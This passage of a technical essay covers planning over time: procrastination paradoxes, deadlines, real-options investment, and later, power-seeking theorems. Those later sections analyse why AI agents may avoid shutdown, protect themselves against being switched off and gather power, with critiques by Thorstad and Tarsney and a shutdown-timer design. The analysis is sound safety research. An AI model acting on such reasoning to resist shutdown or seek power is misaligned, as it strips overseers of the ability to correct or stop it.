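The philosopher John Pollock posed the same problem with a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves every day without limit. An immortal owner who wants to drink it at its best will never open it, because it will always be better the next day. Opening it on any given day seems to be a mistake, but so does never opening it. It seems that no perfect choice exists and that a rational owner must settle for a day that isn't the best.

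Economists ran into this problem when they asked how much a country should save. If each year's savings produce more than they cost, a plan that puts off consumption for another year can always look better than one that doesn't. Tjalling Koopmans, who worked on this in the 1960s, called the result an "indefinitely postponed splurge". The workshop from the section on growing resources has the same problem if it has no final date. Its machines multiply at 10% a day. If the agent discounts at 5% a day, a plan to copy machines until day t and then make paperclips for ever is worth 20e^(0.05t) paperclips today. The value is 20 for t = 0, about 2,970 for t = 100 and about 440,000 for t = 200. Because switching later is always worth more, the agent keeps copying machines and never makes a paperclip.

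A planning window that moves forward with the agent still leaves it without a last date. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, a single reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4 and so on until the agent takes it. An agent that considers only the current step and the next always prefers the next step's reward, so it waits forever and gets nothing. In the workshop, an agent with a 30-day window plans each morning to copy machines for 20 more days and then make paperclips for ten. Because the window moves forward a day each morning, the agent never starts on the paperclips.

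This agent does change its plan, because its weights move forward with it at each step. At step 1 it gives step 3 no weight, but at step 2 it gives step 3 full weight. An agent that knew its weights would change could do better. Suppose it will act only at even steps. At step 1 it waits, because it expects a reward of 2/3 at step 2. At step 2 it acts, because if it waited, it wouldn't act until step 4, which is outside its window. Lattimore and Hutter add that programs for chess and similar games routinely use moving windows, and that serious procrastination seems rare among them, presumably because few games reward a player for endless waiting.

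### Leaving it to a successor

The agents above wait because waiting seems beneficial. In a puzzle from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with advanced AI, waiting has no benefit. An agent wants somebody to press a button at some point, no matter when. At each step, it can press the button or hand over to a successor that has the same goal and reasons in the same way.

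The agent might reason that its successor will act only if the successor has established that the button will get pressed, either by itself or by a later agent. Because the agent trusts its successor's reasoning, it concludes that the button will get pressed whatever it does now, so it doesn't press it. If every later agent reasons the same way, nobody presses the button, even though each agent is sure that somebody will.

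Every step of this argument passes the task along, and none of them ends the chain. If a last agent existed, it would have nobody to trust and would have to press the button itself, so all the earlier agents would be right to rely on it. In an endless series, the agents' confidence rests only on more confidence. Trust in a successor has taken the place of acting. (Leaving a job undone can be sensible if other people really may do it, a case for the next section.)

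*The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) presents a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that makes the problem precise. The theorem concerns an infinite sequence of formal theories, each of which includes Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. If each theory proves that the next one is sound, meaning that whatever the next one proves is true, then none of the theories is true of the ordinary whole numbers. Each can be true only of a "nonstandard" structure, which contains extra elements larger than every ordinary number.

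An agent that cares only about the button being pressed can therefore prove, without contradicting itself, that somebody presses it at some step, even though nobody presses it at step 1, 2, 3 or any later step. The "step" in its proof can be one of the extra elements.

A weaker kind of trust avoids this. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, constructs a series of sound theories, each of which proves only that the next is consistent, meaning that it never contradicts itself. That is enough to trust some of a successor's conclusions. If a consistent theory of this kind proves that a checkable event never happens, it is right, because if the event did happen, the theory could use Peano arithmetic to prove that too, and would contradict itself. But a consistent theory may wrongly prove that an event eventually happens.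 An agent that knows only that its successor is consistent can therefore trust its proof that nothing will ever break the button, but not its proof that someone will eventually press it.

Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* is about how an agent that can improve itself could reason reliably about its future versions, even if they are far more intelligent than it is. Such an agent can't check every later decision in advance, so it needs general grounds for trusting those versions. The paradox shows that these grounds can look harmless at each handover and still fail over the whole series. No real series of agents is endless, so the paradox doesn't show that real systems would behave this way.

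### What stops the delay

A deadline helps both kinds of procrastinator, but its date matters. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student with β = 1/2 who must finish two projects in a three-week course. A week with no project takes 1 unit of effort, a week with one takes 4 and a week with two takes 9. The reward for finishing is 16. In the first week she does nothing and plans to do one project in each of the other two. In the second week she decides to do both in the third. By then the work takes 9 units of effort and she values the reward at only half of 16, or 8, so she drops out despite the course's final deadline. If the teacher also requires one project by the end of the second week, she finishes the course.

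Removing options can help a present-biased agent finish a task, though it would never help a time-consistent one, but choosing which options to remove can be difficult. Tang and colleagues prove that finding a reduced version of a task that a present-biased agent will complete is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large tasks, and probably none exists. Finding the smallest total of intermediate rewards that will keep the agent going, and where to place them, is also NP-hard.

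Dividing the work into smaller pieces takes no options away. Halpern and Saraf (2023) calculate the best division in *Chunking Tasks for Present-Biased Agents*. If a job on the route that takes the least effort is split in two, the first part should contain (b − 1)/(2b − 1) of the work. For b = 2 that is one third, and the agent then treats the job as if b were only 4/3. With more pieces, the first should be easy and the later ones progressively harder. If the designer divides every link in a task into enough pieces, even an exponential loss shrinks to a constant factor.

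On the first Saturday of O'Donoghue and Rabin's example, the report could be split into a part that costs 1 and a part that costs 2. Starting then seems to cost 1 + 2/2 = 2, which is less than the 2.5 for waiting. Once the first part is done, finishing costs 2, which is still less than 2.5, so the person writes the whole report that day. Splitting the report works only if the two parts feel like separate moments and a partly written report has to be started again next week. If the person could finish the remaining two thirds a week later for two thirds of that week's cost, waiting would seem to cost about 1.7, which is less than 2, and they would stop after the first part.

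An unbiased agent with no deadline needs a ranking in which one option comes out best. The table shows several ways to do this for Hutter's reward of (k − 1)/k.

| Remedy | Step at which the agent acts | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | never | 0 |
| Deadline at step 100 | 100 | 0.99 |
| Discounting, γ = 0.95 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Discounting, γ = 0.999 | 32 | 0.97 |
| Acting with a 1% chance at each step | 100 on average | 0.95 on average |
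| Accepting anything within 1% of the limit | 100 | 0.99 |

Discounting ends the postponement here because the reward levels off while the discount weights keep falling. The agent acts at about step 1/√(1 − γ), so a more patient agent waits longer and gets more reward. Discounting also ends the postponement when the reward grows by one point at each step. It fails to do so in the workshop, where the resource grows faster than the agent discounts. Raising the discount rate above the growth rate would end the postponement there, but only by ending all investment, so a final date suits the workshop better.

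Randomised stopping makes sure that the agent acts eventually, but it does worse on average than a fixed date with the same average wait, because very early stops lose more than late ones gain. It is more useful to an agent that can't keep track of the date. If the reward has no upper limit, randomising can even give an infinite expected reward. Suppose the reward equals the number of the step, and the agent tosses a coin at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and stops at the first heads. Its expected reward is

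2 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 + 8 × 1/8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite, although it is certain to stop. Half the time it gets only 2, however, and three times out of four it gets no more than 4. Few people would wait at the button for that.

Accepting a near-best result is the simplest remedy when the reward has a limit. An agent content with 99% of the limit in Hutter's example acts at step 100, and waiting another 100 steps would gain it only 0.005. This remedy fails for EverBetter Wine, because no day comes within 1% of the best if the wine improves without limit. The owner has to choose a fixed quality that is good enough, even though a slightly higher one would always be possible. Choosing a deadline, discount factor or chance of stopping is difficult for the same reason, since a slightly more patient choice always gives a better result by the original, undiscounted measure. An agent that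 kept looking for the best setting would be procrastinating again, so somebody has to pick one without proof that it is the best.

If the agents know which of them is last, the earlier ones have a reason to trust that the button will be pressed, because the last agent can't leave it to a successor. Discounting gives each agent a reason to press the button at once, provided that pressing loses it less reward than waiting would. If each agent instead has at least a 1% chance of pressing the button, whatever it believes about its successors, the chance that the button is still unpressed after 500 steps is below 0.7%.

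## Uncertain deadlines, build times and survival

So far, the factory agent has known the build time, the deadline and the value of its paperclips, and has been sure to survive. Few real planners know this much. Uncertainty can lead the agent to start earlier or later, depending on what it is unsure of and whether it would find out by waiting.

### How long the work will take

Suppose a contractor builds the factory for a fixed price of 100 cups. The build time follows a normal distribution with a mean of 20 days and a standard deviation of 4. If the factory is ready early, guarding it costs 5 cups a day until day 100. If it is late, the agent loses 50 paperclips a day.

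An agent that starts on day 80 has an even chance of being late. Starting a day earlier costs 5 cups if the factory would have been ready on time anyway, and saves 50 paperclips if it would have been late. If p is the chance of being on time, an earlier start is better as long as

50(1 − p) > 5p

The agent should therefore allow enough time to make p equal to 50/55, or about 91%. With a normal distribution, that is 1.34 standard deviations (here 5.3 days) more than the mean, so the agent starts on about day 75.

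| Start | Chance of being on time | Average idle days | Average late days | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| day 80 | 50% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 88 |
| day 78 | 69% | 2.8 | 0.8 | 54 |
| day 75 | 89% | 5.2 | 0.2 | 36 |
| day 70 | 99% | 10.0 | less than 0.1 | 50 |

The safety margin depends on how unpredictable the build time is, not on its length. Doubling the standard deviation doubles the margin to nearly 11 days. If the penalty were 50 for an idle day and 5 for a late day, the margin would be negative, and the agent would start on about day 85.

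In the basic version of the example, an idle factory costs nothing, so an agent that doesn't discount has no preference between starting on day 0 and day 80 if the build time is certain. If the build time is uncertain, the agent prefers to start early, because waiting risks being late and gains nothing.

Parallel tasks need their own margins. In the earlier schedule, the agent ordered the machines on day 83 so that they would arrive on day 92, just as the builders finished the walls. Suppose the walls and the machines are each equally likely to be two days early or two days late. Installation can't begin until both are ready. At least one is late three times out of four, so installation begins on day 93 on average. Ordering the machines four days earlier brings the average back to day 92.

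### When the deadline will come

Now suppose that building takes exactly 20 days, but the agent doesn't know when paperclips will start to count. Each day there is a chance λ that a 100-day paperclip period begins. An agent with no factory at that point loses 20 days of production, or 1,000 paperclips. If keeping a factory ready costs 5 cups a day, readiness is worthwhile when

1,000λ > 5

so λ must be above 0.005, which corresponds to an average wait of less than 200 days.

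If the agent still has to build the factory, at 5 cups a day, the period may begin before the factory is finished. Starting a day earlier gains 50 paperclips only if the deadline arrives within the next 20 days, so the agent should start once the chance of that exceeds 5/50, or 10%. If the daily chance of the deadline arriving is constant, the threshold for that daily chance rises slightly, to about 0.0053.

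Because the daily chance never changes, the agent faces the same choice every morning until the deadline arrives, so it either starts building at once or doesn't prepare. With λ = 0.01, the average wait is 100 days, yet the agent starts on day 0 rather than day 80. With λ = 0.004, it makes only cups until paperclips begin to count.

If the deadline is instead equally likely to fall on any of the next 300 days, the chance that it is close rises with each day it doesn't arrive. The agent starts building on day 100, when 200 possible days remain and the deadline has a 10% chance of falling within the next 20. If it knew the deadline would fall on day 150, the average, it would start on day 130.

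### Whether the agent will survive

Suppose there is a constant risk h per day that somebody switches the agent off. It survives for t days with probability e^(−ht), so a payoff t days away that requires its presence has a weight of

e^(−(r+h)t)

The risk therefore has the same effect as a higher discount rate. The factory agent's threshold of 0.115 a day now applies to r + h. An agent with γ = 0.95 has a rate of 0.051, so it still starts on day 80 if h is below about 0.064. If h is higher, it waits until day 100. If it started earlier once the danger was gone, an observer could conclude that the risk had caused at least some of its apparent impatience.

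The comparison with discounting fails if the finished factory can run without the agent. Suppose it can, the agent doesn't discount, and h is 0.01. An agent that starts on day 80 has only a 37% chance of surviving to finish the factory, which gives an average of about 1,840 paperclips. If it starts on day 0, the chance is 82% and the average is about 4,090. The early start reduces the expected number of cups by only about 50. The risk of not surviving is therefore a reason for the agent to finish early anything that will outlast it, even though it is a reason against preparing for something the agent must be present to do.

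An agent that doesn't know h can learn about it by surviving. If its beliefs about h follow an exponential distribution with mean κ, its chance of surviving for t days is 1/(1 + κt), which is the hyperbolic formula from the previous section. With κ = 0.6, it has the same weights on day 0 as the agent that repeatedly put off building the factory. But if it is still running on day 80, h is probably low, and its κ has fallen to about 0.012. It then values 50 paperclips 20 days later at about 40 cups, so it starts building as planned.

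If an agent can lower h, it may have a reason to protect itself long before it builds anything. Suppose h is 0.005, the agent doesn't discount, and the factory can't run without it. Suppose also that the agent can remove the risk completely by giving up ten days' output of cups.

| When it removes the risk | Expected total |
|---|---|
| days 0 to 9 | 5,520 |
| days 10 to 19 | 5,260 |
| never | 3,120 |

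The factory can wait until day 80 because it has no use before day 100, whereas protection is useful immediately. The value of protection falls as the end approaches, to only about 46 paperclips by day 180. A later section covers limits on an agent's running time, which reduce the motive to seek protection.

### Waiting for news about the payoff

An agent may also be unsure how much its preparation will be worth. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800, takes no time to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10%.

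If the firm builds now, its expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so it gains $300. If it waits a year and builds only if the price rises, it gains

0.5 × (1,650 − 800)/1.1 ≈ $386

Waiting is therefore worth $86 more than building now, even though building now is profitable. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build immediately, because losing a year's sales would outweigh the benefit of avoiding a bad investment.

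Waiting has value because the firm can't get its money back if the price falls, not because the firm dislikes risk. Even if it protected itself against the price change by selling widgets in advance, building now would still gain it only $300. Pindyck points out that investments are usually unrecoverable when the equipment is specific to one industry. A steel plant, for example, loses value whenever demand for steel falls. This gives an agent another reason to leave specific preparation until late.

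McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, study a project whose value V changes randomly all the time. A firm can pay a fixed cost F for it at any date but can never undo the decision. If V grows at an average rate of α, the variance of its growth is σ² and the discount rate is ρ, the firm should invest when

V/F = ε/(ε − 1)

where ε is the solution above 1 of

½σ²ε(ε − 1) + αε = ρ

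With α = 0 and both σ² and ρ at 2% a year, ε is 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. Doubling the variance raises this ratio of value to cost to about 2.6. If the variance stays at 2% but the project loses an average of 5% of its value a year, the ratio is only about 1.2, because the firm loses more by waiting.

McDonald and Siegel also allow for a constant risk that the project suddenly becomes worthless, for instance because a rival releases a better product. They show that the firm should add this risk to its discount rate. An annual risk of 4% lowers the ratio in the first example from 2 to 1.5, so the firm invests sooner. A similar risk made the factory agent start later because it reduced the value of the paperclips, whereas McDonald and Siegel hold the project's present value fixed, so the risk only reduces the value of waiting.

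### When building takes a long time

Pindyck's firm can wait for the news and then immediately sell widgets at the new price. If the factory took a year to build, the firm would miss a year of sales by waiting. It might also be able to abandon an unfinished factory before paying for all of it. To see both effects, suppose the firm pays $100 at the start and $700 on completion a year later.

| Factory | Possible prices next year | Gain from starting now | Gain from waiting a year |
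|---|---|---|---|
| No building time, $800 at once | $150 or $50 | $300 | $386 |
| No building time, $800 at once | $190 or $10 | $300 | $586 |
| One year to build, $100 then $700 | $150 or $50 | $332 | $347 |
| One year to build, $100 then $700 | $190 or $10 | $532 | $529 |

A wider range of possible prices makes waiting more attractive when building takes no time, but favours starting now when building takes a year. If the price falls, the firm abandons the factory and loses only $100. If it rises, the firm has a finished factory a year earlier, and that extra year is worth more at $190 than at $150.

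Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, find a similar reversal for a firm that must meet unpredictable demand, such as an electricity company. The firm pays for both idle capacity and shortages, much as the factory agent does for idle and late days. When a new plant takes one year to build, greater uncertainty makes the firm invest later. When it takes eight years, uncertainty has much less effect and can make the firm invest slightly sooner. With no discounting and a long enough building time, the best plan is the same as if the firm knew demand in advance. They report that Bar-Ilan and Strange found a similar effect on timing in 1996, using a more standard investment model.

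*Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) modifies the 1996 model to make it exactly solvable. Uncertainty always reduces investment when building time is short, but when it is long, a little uncertainty increases investment and a lot reduces it. A long building time doesn't always reverse the usual effect of uncertainty, however. *Implementation lag and the investment decision* (Sarkar and Zhang, 2013) finds that longer delays and greater uncertainty normally make a firm demand a higher return before it invests, unless the project is sufficiently reversible or its value grows fast enough.

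Evidence from real firms mostly supports the ordinary view that waiting is valuable under uncertainty. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (1996) reports that US manufacturing firms invested less when they faced more uncertainty. An average across firms could still hide a different pattern among those with the longest projects.

An agent can learn some things only by starting work. In another paper, Pindyck separates uncertainty about outside prices from uncertainty about the time, effort and materials a project will need, which the firm resolves only by building. Suppose a factory is worth $100 and will cost either $60 or $160, with equal chances. The average cost is $110, which is more than the factory is worth. But if the first $20 of work reveals the actual cost, the firm can stop if it is $160. Half the time it spends another $40 and gets the $100 factory, and half the time it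 loses $20, so it gains $10 on average by starting.

### When the later goal is unknown

An agent may know that its objective will include something new from day 100 without knowing what. Suppose it will be either paperclips or staples, with equal probability, and the agent finds out which on day 100. A specialised factory makes 50 items a day of one product. It takes 20 days to build, and building it before day 100 leaves the agent with 100 fewer cups. The same is true of a flexible factory, which makes 40 items a day of either product. If the agent doesn't have the right specialised factory on day 100, it builds one then, when cups no longer count.

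| Preparation before day 100 | Cups | Expected later output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| One specialised factory | 900 | 4,500 | 5,400 |
| The flexible factory | 900 | 4,800 | 5,700 |
| Both specialised factories | 800 | 5,000 | 5,800 |

The agent should build both specialised factories, even though it knows one will be useless. Having the right factory on day 100 adds 1,000 items, so building one early is worth giving up 100 cups if the chance of needing it is above 10%. With four equally likely products, though, the flexible factory is best, because building it requires giving up the same number of cups however many products there are. If the agent could find out by day 80 which product would count, it should wait, since it could still have the right factory ready on time.

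Uncertainty can also stop preparation temporarily. In *Wait-and-see*, Stokey (2016) models firms that stop investing while unsure about a one-time change in tax policy, then carry out the postponed projects once they know the outcome. Waiting makes sense for such firms if the news will come soon and they lose little by postponing.

Preparation can also create choices. According to *options approach to capital investment* (2009), companies that ignore this invest too little in research and development. A research project may look unprofitable by itself but make later investments possible if the market improves. General preparation likewise gives an agent with an uncertain goal more options later, as when the workshop copies versatile machines before deciding what to make.

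Committing early can also remove choices. McDonald and Siegel describe a government considering a canal through Everglades National Park. If it waits, it can still build the canal later, but it can't restore the park's ecology after building it. They therefore argue that the government should build only if the expected benefits exceed the costs by a certain margin.

These reasons for keeping options open don't apply to the cup-maker, which gives no weight to any replacement goal. But an agent with the fixed goal of making whatever its customer orders on day 100 has a reason to prepare for several possible orders.

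### When somebody else might do the work

If several agents want the same thing, each may wait for another to do the work. Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith (2025), in *It’s Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, study this in what they call labour games. A group has to complete U units of work within T steps, where T is greater than U. At each step, every agent chooses whether to do one unit or stay idle. Agent i pays a penalty r_i for each unit it does and f_i if the group fails. Failure is worse for each agent than doing one unit, and the agents can't communicate except through their work. The ratio

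x_i = f_i/r_i

is the agent's capacity, meaning the number of units it could do before failure would be just as good.

An agent working alone does the work if its capacity is at least U, and it is indifferent to when. If there may be other agents, it should stay idle for the first T − U steps in case they do some of the work. If nobody does, it works through the remaining steps and finishes on the last one. In the factory example, with 20 days of work due by day 100, this means starting on day 80. The possibility of help breaks the tie between early and late starts, as a small discount rate did.

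Some groups fail even though cooperation would benefit everyone. Suppose a task takes ten units of work and each of two agents can do six. Both would be better off doing five units each than failing, but neither starts, because its work might be wasted if the other doesn't join in. Schiavone and colleagues prove that under their assumptions, only agents willing to do the whole task alone ever contribute.

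They tested this with four agents that learned by trial and error over about 10,000 games. The task took 10 to 12 units, and the agents' capacities were 12, 12, 6 and 2. The agents didn't discount future rewards, so impatience can't explain any delay. The two most capable agents learned to do about half the work each and to finish at the last moment, while each of the others contributed less than one unit per game on average. The group rarely failed. The time limit was only two to four steps longer than a single agent would have needed, so the experiment provides little evidence about delays over long periods.

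Cutting the penalty for each agent's first unit by 90% led the less capable agents to do about one unit per game. Telling every agent the others' penalties also spread the work more evenly, but the group failed more often. Schiavone and colleagues suggest that full information turned the task into a game of chicken, in which each agent tries to make the others give way.

They also conclude that without a hard deadline, the agents would put off the task forever. That follows only if the agents lose nothing by waiting. In the factory example, each day of delay after day 80 saves 5 cups but loses 50 paperclips unless somebody else does that day's building. The agent should therefore wait only if it is more than 90% sure that somebody else will. An uncertain build time would make it start even earlier.

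Other agents can also give an agent a reason to start sooner. *Doing It When Others Do* (Cerrone, 2020) examines present-biased people who would rather do an unpleasant task with someone else, and finds that company can reduce or worsen their procrastination, depending on the conditions. Pindyck notes that a firm may have to invest quickly to keep a rival out, even though it would otherwise wait for more information. In a research race, a rival may already have succeeded without anyone knowing. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) models a race in which the results of each attempt arrive after a delay, so investors have to weigh the possible reward before they know how earlier attempts turned out.

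## Discount rates, time limits and the pursuit of power

An agent that doesn't yet know what its customer will order has a reason to prepare for several orders. Many researchers who worry about advanced AI argue more broadly that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to gather power, such as money, machines or safety from people who might switch it off. This is the best-known case of instrumental convergence, and it depends on the agent's patience. In the workshop, for example, an agent that discounted future rewards faster than its machines multiplied never built up any capacity, whatever it wanted to make.

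Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied the claim mathematically by asking which actions are optimal for most goals. Their agent moves among a finite set of states, each with its own reward, and its action in one state determines its chances of reaching each of the others. (The technical name for such a setting is a Markov decision process.) They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well the agent could do, on average, under a random reward function:

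POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect from s onwards, and E averages over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can't change. The fraction turns the rest into a weighted average reward per step, so power stays finite as γ approaches 1.

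Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4.

Some options are worth more to an impatient agent. Suppose the agent can stay in a room or step into a side room, but must come straight back. Its power is then

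(2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ)

which falls from 2/3 when γ is near 0 to about 0.58 when γ is near 1. An impatient agent cares only about the next step, so the side room is as good as a second place to live. A patient agent can spend at most half its time there.

### When the more powerful choice depends on γ

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis, describes a case in which the more power-seeking of two actions changes with the discount factor. A small building shows how this can happen. At a fork, the agent can go down to a hall or up to a landing. From the hall it can enter either of two galleries, but both lead to the same cellar, where it must stay. From the landing it can enter only one passage, but at the end it can choose between two rooms and stay in either. With the same random rewards as before,

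POWER(hall) = (1 − γ) × 2/3 + γ × 1/2

POWER(landing) = (1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 2/3

The next step has a weight of 1 − γ, and all later steps together have a weight of γ. An agent in the hall has a choice only at the next step, while an agent on the landing has a choice only after that.

| Discount factor γ | Power of the hall | Power of the landing | More power-seeking action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.52 | down |
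| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.58 | neither |
| 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.65 | up |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.67 | up |

The thesis proves a general rule for each end of the table. If moves are deterministic and the rewards for different states are drawn independently from the same distribution, the most power-seeking action at γ = 0 leads to the state with the most immediate exits. At γ = 1, if the agent can stay where it is, no action can be expected to increase its power.

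The second rule holds even though gathering resources is supposed to be the main way of gaining power. At γ = 1 a delay doesn't reduce a reward's value, so an agent that could get rich eventually is already as powerful as one that is rich now, and hurrying doesn't give it more power. The workshop agent had a reason to start copying machines on day 0 because it had a final date. An agent with an endless task and no discounting doesn't have that reason to hurry, but it still has a strong reason to preserve its options, because it can lose power by closing them off.

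### What the theorems prove

How much power a state gives an agent depends on which reward functions are likely. If the agent's only possible goal is to be off, for example, the shutdown state gives it the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore look for results that hold for "most" reward functions. By their definition, one action is better than another for most reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many ways of reassigning its rewards among the states favour the first action as favour the second.

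Their main theorem concerns an agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future, which they treat as the case γ = 1. Such an agent cares only about how it ends up dividing its time among the states. Take two sets of these long-run patterns, D and D′, that the agent can reach from its present state. The theorem has two conditions:

- D must contain a copy of D′, meaning that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every pattern in D′ into one in D.
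- The patterns in D and D′ must share no states with any other pattern that could be the best one for some reward function.

Under most reward functions, the agent is then at least as likely to end up in D as in D′. If D contains another pattern that is uniquely best under some reward function, the same is not true with D and D′ swapped.

Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave. One corollary is that an agent of this kind tends not to end up in any particular state like that if others are available, so it tends to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player that runs into a ghost can reach only one final screen, while a player that stays alive can still reach thousands of long-run patterns. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's own score.

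A second fork shows how much patience matters. One exit leads to shutdown. The other leads to a corridor, where the agent can't stop, and then to nine rooms, where it can stay. If each reward is again a random number between 0 and 1, the chance that shutdown is the best choice is

0.5 − 0.4γ

With γ near 0, the agent compares only the shutdown state with the corridor, so the chance that it chooses shutdown is about one half. The chance falls to 30% at γ = 0.5 and 12% at γ = 0.95. As γ approaches 1, it falls to 10%, because shutdown is then one of ten places where the agent could stay forever.

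Turner and colleagues also have results that hold for every discount factor, but these require the options after one action to include a copy of the options after the other at every step, not just in the long run. The corridor does not meet this requirement because the agent has to pass through it, whereas the agent stays in the shutdown state once it enters.

| Discount factor | Result | Status |
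|---|---|---|
| Any γ from 0 to 1 | An action that keeps more options open tends to give more power and to be optimal | proved, if the options match step by step |
| γ = 1 | The agent tends to end up where it has more long-run options, and to avoid shutdown | proved, if the long-run patterns match |
| Close enough to 1 | An action that gives strictly more power at γ = 1 still does so | proved |
| Close to 1 | Agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others | conjecture |

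The third result concerns power rather than behaviour. Turner and colleagues prove certain tendencies for agents at γ = 1 and leave to later work whether these also hold just below it. The theorems also assume that the environment is finite and fully observable, and that the agent always acts optimally. According to *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, a forum post about extending them, early versions were even narrower and applied only to infinitely farsighted agents whose actions had deterministic results.

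The action that leads to more power is sometimes optimal for only a minority of reward functions. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples at γ = 1, one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the second is optimal for two thirds of random reward functions. This can happen because power measures how much reward an agent can get on average, and an action can raise that average without being the best choice for most reward functions. Heavier discounting can make the mismatch larger. In an example from the thesis, the branch with less power is optimal for about 91% of random reward functions at γ = 0.12.

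### From avoiding shutdown to wider harm

Turner and colleagues say that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) points out that an argument for catastrophe has to show that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He thinks the theorems show at most that agents would avoid shutdown. A tendency to avoid shutdown would help explain why people couldn't easily stop an agent already trying to take control, but it gives little reason to expect an agent to want control.

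Thorstad considers two ways to close the gap. The first is that an agent that wants to keep its options open might take as many resources as it can, partly so that people can't use them to limit it. But removing people might also close off options, since the agent would have fewer others to interact with, and its preference for options may not be strong enough to justify a catastrophe. The second is to define power as the ability to achieve goals, which makes all agents power-seeking by definition. In that sense, an agent that wants to save the whales also seeks power. Thorstad compares power to money, which is useful for many of his goals, though he wouldn't rob a bank to get it.

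This criticism seems right about what the theorems establish. How much an agent would do to avoid shutdown also depends heavily on its discount factor. With γ = 0.95 per day, an agent's entire future is worth at most 20 days' output, so it would never give up more than that for safety. With γ = 0.9999, it might give up to 10,000 days' output. A very patient agent could therefore find drastic precautions worthwhile even against a small risk, but only if it saw people as a threat and put little value on their welfare.

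Thorstad also questions whether the tendency to avoid shutdown is hard to remove. Designers could replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything else the agent could do, so the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. One could reply that a sensible agent would see these states as much the same, but the prediction that it would avoid shutdown depends on counting them separately.

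The example does show that counting states alone proves little. One could instead count only options that differ in ways that might matter for a plausible goal. Dreamland and shutdown would then each count as roughly one option, and the world outside would still offer many more. But that argument needs an assumption about which goals are plausible, and the theorems don't include one. Turner has also become more sceptical. In 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a forum post on the theorems. He called the post correct in its narrow claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives an unrealistic picture of the role of reward in training.

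Thorstad made an earlier version of his case in a working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) responds to that paper, and to similar doubts from Dmitri Gallow, by looking for a more general argument. He objects that the existing theorems assume a particular kind of goal, a discounted sum of separate rewards. The agent in his model makes a series of choices, with chance events in between, and ends at one of a finite number of outcomes. It can value the outcomes in any way, and it doesn't discount.

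In this framework, a position gives an agent more power if it offers a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If one position offers everything that another does and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If that position extends the range in every direction, almost any agent will choose it and will accept some loss or risk to reach it. Survival usually meets the first condition, because a surviving agent could do nothing and get roughly what it would have got by being destroyed. The case for avoiding shutdown therefore doesn't depend on exponential discounting.

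Tarsney's argument doesn't involve choosing a discount factor, but it still depends on patience. An outcome here can include everything that happens for centuries. An impatient agent ranks outcomes almost entirely by their early parts, and a random ranking will hardly ever do that, so the argument's random agents are in effect patient.

Tarsney also proves that no ranking by power can predict random agents' choices in every case. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In another, it can give any one outcome a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. An agent that likes all but one of the outcomes prefers the first position, because it is sure to get an outcome it likes there and has only a 5/6 chance in the second. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which raises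 its chance from 1/3 to 1/2. Predicting which position a random agent will choose therefore requires knowing which kind of agent is more common.

The argument is strongest for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most goals would make such power attractive, unless the agent already expected to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal in the attempt. The argument is much weaker in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and may rule out other desirable things, such as a quiet private life.

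More power for one agent also doesn't always mean less for others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to give way if anybody asks for a different topping, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, and that is also when one agent's gaining power would harm another. Tarsney leaves a formal treatment of this to later work, so neither side has yet shown when an agent that avoids shutdown would go on to disempower people.

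### A shutdown timer

If a long future makes power attractive to an agent, giving the agent a short task should reduce that attraction. The method described earlier for joining two periods into one goal offers a simple way to build a time limit into an agent's utility function. During the first period, the agent earns reward for its task. In the second, which can be as short as one step, it receives a large penalty if it hasn't shut down.

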